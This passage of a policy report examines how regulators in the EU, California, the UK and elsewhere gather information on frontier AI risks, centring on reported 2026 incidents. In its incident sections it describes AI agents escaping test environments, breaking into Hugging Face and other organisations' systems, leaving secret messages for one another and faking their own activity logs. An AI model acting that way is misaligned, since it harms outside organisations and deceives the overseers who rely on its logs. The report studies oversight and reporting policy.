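Most of the information the AI Office routinely receives comes through a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that independent experts wrote the Code, published on 10 July 2025, to help companies comply with the Act. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply. However, the Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its legal obligations.

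Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework, a report on each model, and reports on serious incidents.

#### The safety framework

The framework describes how the company assesses and manages systemic risk. In it, the company must define risk tiers, state what level of risk it will accept, and outline the safeguards needed at each tier. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets unredacted access within five business days. The company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of its models poses an unacceptable risk.

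Signatories must also estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. SB 53 has no similar requirement. A register keeper who knew that two companies expected to reach a higher tier of cyber risk next spring could arrange a review of the entry before then.

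The forecasts would be hard to combine because the Code lets each company define its own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. One company's third tier might be equivalent to another's second. California's frameworks have the same problem.

#### The report on each model

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues divide the process into four steps:

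1. The company identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for them.
2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations, outside information and risk modelling, and estimates how large the risk is.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this report describes the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and mitigated its risks, and the company must send it to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. It is closer to a register entry than any report under the state laws. It should contain a scenario, an estimate, some evidence and a description of the safeguards, although the estimate can be qualitative and the scenario covers only one company's model.

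Signatories run lighter tests at set points during development, but the Model Report is tied to release. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, the AI Office may not receive a Model Report on it. Cal OES would at least be due a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

The public will usually see less than the AI Office does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks, with an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Californian frameworks are public but may be redacted, whereas European officials receive complete frameworks that can otherwise stay private. The European arrangement is better for a government register, as long as officials have time to read what they receive.

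#### Incident reports

The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Kind of serious incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
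| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, gives the two shortest deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has more time to report a death than a breach, which can keep spreading while the company writes its report. The reporting period begins once the company reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

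A signatory must report stolen model weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement covers thefts that US state laws leave out.

The reports must also contain more than the short statement Cal OES receives. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, whereas amending the Cal OES statement is optional. An official who learns the root cause can record which safeguard failed and ask whether other companies rely on the same one.

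Signatories must also look for incidents beyond their own systems by monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. This should uncover some cases that a company's own staff would miss.

### Which large developers did not sign

In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller companies, and the Commission says the safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. xAI signed that chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright.

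Meta is the most prominent Western developer that has not signed the Code. It declined in 2025, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and the September list includes neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that they do. But they haven't promised to send a framework within five days or a Model Report before release, so the AI Office may have to ask non-signatories such as Meta for these documents. A register based on the Code's routine reports would therefore be missing the most information about companies that haven't signed, including some whose models anyone can download and run.

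### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this exempts few of today's leading models.

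A large fine deters companies only if someone can detect the breach. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit holding the new powers has 36 staff. The AI Office also has outside scientific advisers and a channel for whistleblowers. Still, 36 people is not many to read the frameworks and model reports, follow up incidents and check whether companies have left anything out.

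According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if these fail. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Code's reports should already cover much of this, so the questions suggest that the AI Office found the reports incomplete or had not received them from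 every provider.

The AI Office then turned to the summer's incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

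The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not announced any fine under these rules.

The investigations would test how far the duty to assess risk extends. The Act exempts research activities, and both escapes happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it mentions risks from a model's development as well as its release. If the experts are right, a company could run dangerous tests on an unreleased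 model without having to give the AI Office any assessment of them, and the EU would lose its main advantage over California for the models that officials know least about.

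## Did reporting duties catch the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Over the next ten weeks, more incidents at OpenAI and other companies became public. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but the state learned of the break-in from public announcements.

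### Who learned of the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The prototype did most of the damage. Each model ran as many separate agents, and OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The managers who handled it did not understand what the earlier signs meant, and testing resumed. From 10 July, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

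Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

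The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but nobody has reported an injury.

### The incidents that came to light afterwards

Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs for anything similar and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. These cases were public by early August, when AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered them. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators on 10 August that an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake, and that one of the models involved was not a frontier model (CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

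The dates of most other disclosures come from Mission Local, a letter to OpenAI from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar, and the Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

| Public since | What happened | Who announced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early August | Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic |
| 4 August | GPT-5.6 Sol agents took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during a cyber test | UK AI Security Institute |
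| By 10 August | A Meta system gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation | Meta |
| 4 September | OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| 24 September | An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June | Australia's prime minister |
| 25 September | OpenAI agents used US government websites in unexpected ways, without any sign of a break-in | OpenAI |
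| 25 September | Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website | Transluce, an AI research lab |

According to Ortutay, Google had also had such incidents by 30 September. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models on 26 September and delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, two days later.

Someone other than the developer made the first public announcement of five of the eight events (the seven in the table plus the Hugging Face break-in). None of the first announcements is known to have come from a mandatory AI incident report.

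### Did the Hugging Face intrusion meet California's definition?

California's reported position is that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, as Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing. He did not say which part of the definition the incident did not meet. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and the incident fits some much better than others.

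Nobody has reported a death or injury, which rules out the categories for stolen model weights and loss of control.

Loss of control would best describe the event, but that category requires someone to have been hurt, and nobody was. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, would not give the incident a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation, though his answer made little difference to whether this category applied.

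It is less clear whether the event counts as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." Hugging Face suffered harm from a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, a type of conduct the law lists. But the damage was far below $1 billion, so the event could qualify only under the broader reading of that phrase, and only if the escape carried a risk of catastrophe.

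The strongest argument for a duty to report comes from the deception category. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs looks like deception of OpenAI, which monitors them.

The law exempts an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nothing in its account suggests that it wanted the agents to deceive its staff, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

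The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree, and the law leaves the first judgement to the developer. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But the agents were trying to get test answers, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Lindsay told legislators that these conditions did not represent normal use.

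Snow gave the state's position on 10 August, before METR's findings came out on 26 August. Cal OES does not appear to have publicly revisited the question since. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local only that the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company.

Not everyone accepts that the event fell below the threshold. On 7 December, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents had met it. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and has introduced a bill to widen the definition. That assessment seems right for the deception category, but it overstates the case for the two categories that require death or injury.

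The other incidents were even less clearly reportable. Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open, and Guru described no deception of the company. SB 53 also encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier, so one of Anthropic's three cases may have fallen outside the duty for that reason alone. The Australian portal held aggregate statistics, and the Australian government found that no personal information had leaked.

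New York and Illinois copied the four categories, so their officials would face the same doubt if the same thing happened in 2027. Other US laws don't fill the gap. Public companies must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, and all 50 states require notice of some breaches of personal data. But *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that if neither rule applies, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it.

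### How many reports has Cal OES received?

The number of reports received through California's portal is not public. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had arrived. He said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, then said OpenAI's had not met the threshold. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the portal, gives no count. The first official summary is due on 1 January 2027.

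Developers also use the portal to submit summaries of risk from internal use. These may be more relevant here, because the model that did most of the damage existed only inside OpenAI. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from using that model internally, it had to send Cal OES a summary. But the summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one that mentioned the model, or whether such a summary would have alarmed its readers.

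Snow also told legislators, seven months after the law took effect, that Cal OES had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations after the incidents and was still writing procedures for handling serious reports.

### Was it a serious incident under EU law?

The EU AI Act's definition requires serious harm, though not a catastrophe. Nobody died, and there is no sign that the break-in seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had to clean up its systems and replace credentials, which may or may not count as serious harm to property. The incident might also qualify if the private data included personal information about people in the EU, because the intrusion may then have breached rules that protect their fundamental right to data protection.

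The Code of Practice gives a firmer basis for a report. OpenAI signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. This incident should qualify, since the agents broke into another company's servers and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its models, a first report would have been due by 25 July.

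Euractiv stated in its headline that OpenAI had not reported a security incident. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because the Act's threshold is vague and the Act exempts research. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI should have reported it without being asked.

The EU definition therefore came closer than California's to covering the best-known AI incident of the year, but it was still unclear whether the EU definition applied.

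### Reactions from the law's author and from OpenAI

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the compromise that produced it. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

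SB 53 was once broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from just before the bill passed, lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The last change probably explains why stolen weights and loss of control now count as incidents only when someone is hurt.

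Newsom's office responded to Wiener's criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI proposed going beyond reporting by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity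 incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because it can absorb costs that smaller competitors can't.

That may be so, but the monitoring proposal addresses a weakness in any duty to report, which is that developers can only report what they have noticed. OpenAI noticed the break-in after the victim did.

### Did the duty fail, or did it work as written?

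Snow himself acknowledged that the incidents had come to light through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation", which suggests that the reporting duties failed. The failure is worse because of SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. The summer's escapes provided some of the year's most informative evidence, and the duty to report incidents is not known to have produced any of it.

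The defence of the high threshold is that legislators chose it knowing it would exclude loss of control without injury, and that California can revise it now that it has seen a real case. No one has shown that a company broke the law. In the meantime, voluntary disclosure worked fairly well. OpenAI published a long technical report, whereas SB 53 requires a short statement. Even Bauer-Kahan said that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

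The defence is mostly right about compliance, apart from the doubt over deception. But the charge of failure matters more for a risk register, which needs a record of incidents and near misses whether or not anyone was at fault. Voluntary disclosure is a poor way to get that record. OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack and told law enforcement, when staying silent would have been hard. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if there were no victim.

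A wider definition would fix only part of this. If California had required developers to report every unauthorised entry into an outside system, the 15-day limit would have started on 20 July at the latest, when OpenAI understood what had happened, and the report would have been due by 4 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, before either deadline, so the wider definition would have guaranteed that officials heard about the incident, but not that they heard sooner.

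The wider duty could have made more difference for the German website in May and the Australian portal in June. No reporting duty would have helped if OpenAI didn't know about those events when they happened. If it did know, a report from OpenAI would have let California know that the company's agents were reaching outside systems, weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, are a harder case. A report on them would have been the most useful of all. But the managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand what those signs meant, and a developer that doesn't recognise a warning is unlikely to report it, however broadly the law defines an incident.

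## Can a regulator demand what the reports leave out?

An information notice, unlike a disclosure duty, lets an official choose the questions. The company has to answer them even if it thinks the matter trivial. Regulators in Britain, the EU and several US states have such powers, and in 2026 some used them on OpenAI.

### How an Ofcom information notice works

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and to protect children from other harmful material.

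Ofcom's *Volume 6 illegal harms consultation* describes notices as a way to get information for exercising its online safety functions, or for "deciding whether to exercise" them. Ofcom therefore doesn't need evidence of a breach before it asks. It can also question people other than the company it is worried about, if they appear to hold the information.

The notice must specify what Ofcom wants, why, by when, and what could happen if the company doesn't comply. Ofcom often sends a draft first so that the company can raise problems, such as not keeping the data in the form requested. Part 7 of the Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, lets the company withhold legally privileged material. A similar exclusion for AI developers could matter a lot after an incident, because a developer that investigates through its lawyers may be able to withhold its frankest account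 of what went wrong.

Besides asking for existing documents, Ofcom can require a provider to run a test and hand over the results, or to let an authorised person view certain information remotely in real time, as Ofcom's *Consultation online safety information gathering guidance* explains. A regulator with similar powers over AI developers could order one to repeat an experiment with better logging, or to search its old logs for escapes it hadn't noticed. Anthropic found its three cases through a voluntary search of this kind.

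Ignoring a notice is an offence punishable by a fine. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information, or destroying information to keep it from Ofcom, can lead to up to two years in prison. Ofcom may also require the company to name a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies. If the company commits an information offence and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager can be prosecuted too.

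Most cases would go through the civil route instead. Ofcom issues a provisional notice of contravention, considers the company's response, and decides whether to impose a penalty. The maximum is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

If the company's own answers aren't enough, Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports on a specified matter at the company's expense. The company must help the expert, and Ofcom can take enforcement action if it doesn't. During an investigation, Ofcom can also interview staff and inspect business premises, sometimes without a warrant, according to *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Bristows. For an AI register, the power to commission an expert's report would probably be the most valuable. Someone who understood network isolation could judge how well a developer's barriers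 worked, which the developer's own description can't establish.

### Which AI companies the Act reaches

Ofcom has these powers for online safety, but they cover frontier AI only partly. The Act applies to services where users can encounter one another's content, search services, and sites that publish pornography. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that a chatbot service can be covered if users can share its output or their own custom bots with each other, or if it searches several websites or databases to produce an answer.

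That covers some products of the largest developers, including Google's search engine and Meta's social networks, but the Act does not cover all chatbots. When Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images that spread on X in January 2026, Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app because of how the Act treats chatbots. The following month, the government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to chatbots outside the existing categories.

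A developer that only trains models, or sells access to them to other businesses, does not provide a regulated service. Ofcom might still send it a notice as a third party, but only for an online safety purpose. Ofcom could ask how a model came to produce illegal images on a social network, but it would struggle to justify asking whether an unreleased model had escaped from a hacking test, which is the information the UK's AI risk register most needs from companies. Parliament would have to create an equivalent power for frontier AI.

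### What happened when 4chan and TikTok answered badly

Ofcom asked 4chan, a US-based message board, for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, but 4chan didn't answer. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days until it provided the information, so it could owe at most £26,000 under that decision. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. The company had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that the demands violated its right to free speech.

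In 2023, for a report comparing how platforms protected children, Ofcom asked TikTok how many people used Family Pairing, the app's parental controls. TikTok sent figures that September but told Ofcom in December that they were inaccurate. It did not supply accurate figures until 28 March 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline, and even then it supplied only some of them. Ofcom had to delay its report and remove the details about TikTok's controls.

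Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 for giving it an inaccurate answer. TikTok blamed a technical problem, so the case shows that a regulator can punish inaccuracy without proving that anybody lied. Ofcom used its powers under an earlier regime for video-sharing platforms, not the *Online Safety Act*, so the case is little guide to the newer criminal offences.

The TikTok case should still worry anyone who keeps a register, because Ofcom learned of the error from TikTok. If the company had not checked its figures, or had kept quiet, the wrong numbers might have gone into the published report. Seven months is also a long delay for frontier AI. At the rate Narayan gave Parliament, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 2.6 times as long in that time.

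### Article 91 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission can also send a request if its scientific panel asks for one and shows that it needs the information for its work.

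In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. If it asks a company to describe every escape from its test environments and the company describes only three out of ten, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer, even if everything in the reply is true.

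The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the main duties, and the Commission can fine a provider for negligence alone. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to prepare for requests by setting up legal review and accuracy checks, and by deciding who in the company will manage the reply.

Ofcom can threaten a higher fine than the Commission, and Article 91 has no equivalent to Ofcom's named senior manager or the risk of prison. But it matters more here that the Commission can question the right companies about the right subject. It has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

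The Commission may only ask for information it needs to assess compliance, so it couldn't send a request just to improve a register. This limit rarely matters for a released model, because the provider must assess the model's systemic risks and almost any fact about those risks bears on whether it did so properly. But for an experiment inside a laboratory, a company could argue that the Act's research exemption applies and that the Commission has no compliance to assess. The dispute over whether the Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes therefore also affects what the Commission may find out about them.

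### The US reporting order of 2023

The US federal government came close to a system that combined regular reports with follow-up questions. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing industrial supplies in the national interest. The act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base.

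Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies would have to report:

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
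- the results of adversarial ("red-team") tests

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The government could compare a company's account of its training plans with what it knew about the available machines.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would state whether it had plans above the threshold. The department would then send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. This was a sensible design for a register. Officials would learn from the first notification that a model existed or was coming, often long before release, and could use each set of answers to write better questions the next time.

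President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the department never finalised the rule. The episode is weak evidence on whether compelled federal reporting would have worked, because it ended before quarterly reporting began. It shows more clearly that such a duty may not last, since a president can create it quickly under an old statute but the next president can end it on the first day in office.

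### California's subpoenas to OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has provided the best test so far of demanding information from a frontier developer, and the matter has ended up in court. An investigative subpoena works much like an information notice, but if the recipient resists, a state official generally has to ask a judge to enforce it.

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 30 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of that investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball reports that OpenAI said the same day that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about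 "misaligned activity" by its models. The notices covered cases where a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have made a service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, 47 days after that subpoena. His allegations are in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. No court has ruled on them.

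Bonta's most striking allegation is that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that his press release gives the figure as "at least 80".) Only a handful of OpenAI's incidents had received individual public attention by then. If the allegation is true, an attorney general obtained information through direct questioning that no disclosure duty is known to have produced.

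A count alone would still be of little use in a register, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden web page and an agent that took over a server might each count as one loss of control. An official would need to know what happened in each case. The count also can't be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one episode may affect several organisations and another may be confined to OpenAI's own network.

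Bonta alleges that OpenAI thwarted the investigation by refusing to give detailed information on "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms.

He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. Headwaters Wire adds an allegation that the company did not set up the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

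OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement to CNBC in which a spokesperson pointed to the company's detailed technical report, a separate independent report that it commissioned and published, and its notices to affected organisations. OpenAI said that the suit singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

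Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 would have required, but it could still have withheld details of other incidents from an investigator. The quoted statement does not address the figure of 80 or explain what the company held back and why. The company might have had a lawful reason, such as privilege or an objection that the demands were too broad, and a judge may have to decide whether it did.

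The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta wants an injunction, repayment of money and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. The lawsuit also allows Bonta to seek documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision. This may add more to the state's knowledge of AI risk than the penalties would, but it could take a long time.

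### Knowing what to ask

A subpoena from Alabama shows that officials base their questions on what is already public. Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it on 24 August, after the state had joined others in a letter demanding transparency from OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident by reference to an OpenAI blog post and a Hugging Face report. Some of its 16 requests quote the blog post or a Reuters story almost phrase by phrase. If Hugging Face had said nothing in July, Alabama would have had little basis for these requests.

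Officials can reduce this problem by asking broadly. Request 12 covers every other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model or agent, and request 11 covers other cases in which a model or agent found or used credentials on public services. Alabama could write both requests without knowing of a particular incident. It also asked for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, which could lead investigators to people who know what else to ask.

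A broad request, such as one for "all documents" about every intrusion, might cover millions of pages of agent logs. A company can reasonably object to that, or comply by burying the important page. More seriously, the company may not know the answer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely primarily on other AI systems to monitor models under test or use prompts to restrain them. If those monitors miss an escape, or if agents fake their own logs as OpenAI's did, an honest company can send a regulator a false answer, and the threat of prison for lying doesn't prevent that.

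Foreign companies are even harder to compel. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that persistently disobeys, and the EU can withdraw a model from its market. These threats matter to a developer that wants British or European customers, but much less to one that publishes its model weights for anyone to download and has no staff or assets in the regulator's jurisdiction. Regulators can also struggle with local companies. California says it still can't get proper answers from OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

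Defenders of information notices can reply that much of this describes a first attempt. Officials who send repeated notices learn which records a company keeps, and can check each answer against earlier ones and against its competitors' answers. A company that expects another round also has more reason to correct a mistake, particularly if the penalty for an incomplete answer is 3% of its turnover. Alabama built some of this into a single demand by requiring OpenAI to preserve its records, supplement its answers as new information appeared, and provide an affidavit with them.

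The reply is convincing when a company has recorded the incident and needs access to the regulator's market. If OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, an official can demand the date, model, failed safeguard and consequences of each one, and any refusal becomes much easier to prove. Repeated notices would be less effective at uncovering incidents that OpenAI missed, unless the regulator could also order a new search of the logs and have someone else check the result.

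## How complete and accurate are developers' own accounts of risk?

A register built from mandatory reports and answers to official questions can only be as complete and accurate as what developers know and are willing to write down. Developers know a great deal, but their accounts omit some details, describe others vaguely, and miss some risks that developers haven't noticed.

### Why a government would want to rely on developers

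The best argument for relying on developers is that only they have the training records, the logs of what customers do with the model, the results of internal tests, and the model itself, including versions they never released.

The volume of records alone would prevent most outsiders from checking a developer's account. After Anthropic found that its models had entered other organisations' systems, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It filtered them for signs of internet access and had Claude, its own model, review the 9.2 million that remained.

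Some of what governments already know about AI risk comes from companies. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' own security analyses when they describe criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government without early access to those models would have struggled to learn this on its own.

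In September 2024, before California passed SB 53, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended building on the industry's expertise, but with independent checks on companies' safety claims, because it found "systemic opacity in key areas". It listed safety practices and testing before release among the subjects on which outsiders lacked information.

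A developer's account of a risk can fall short because the company leaves out something it knows, describes it too vaguely to be useful, or doesn't know about it. These problems need different remedies, and someone reading the account often can't tell which one it has.

### How much companies publish

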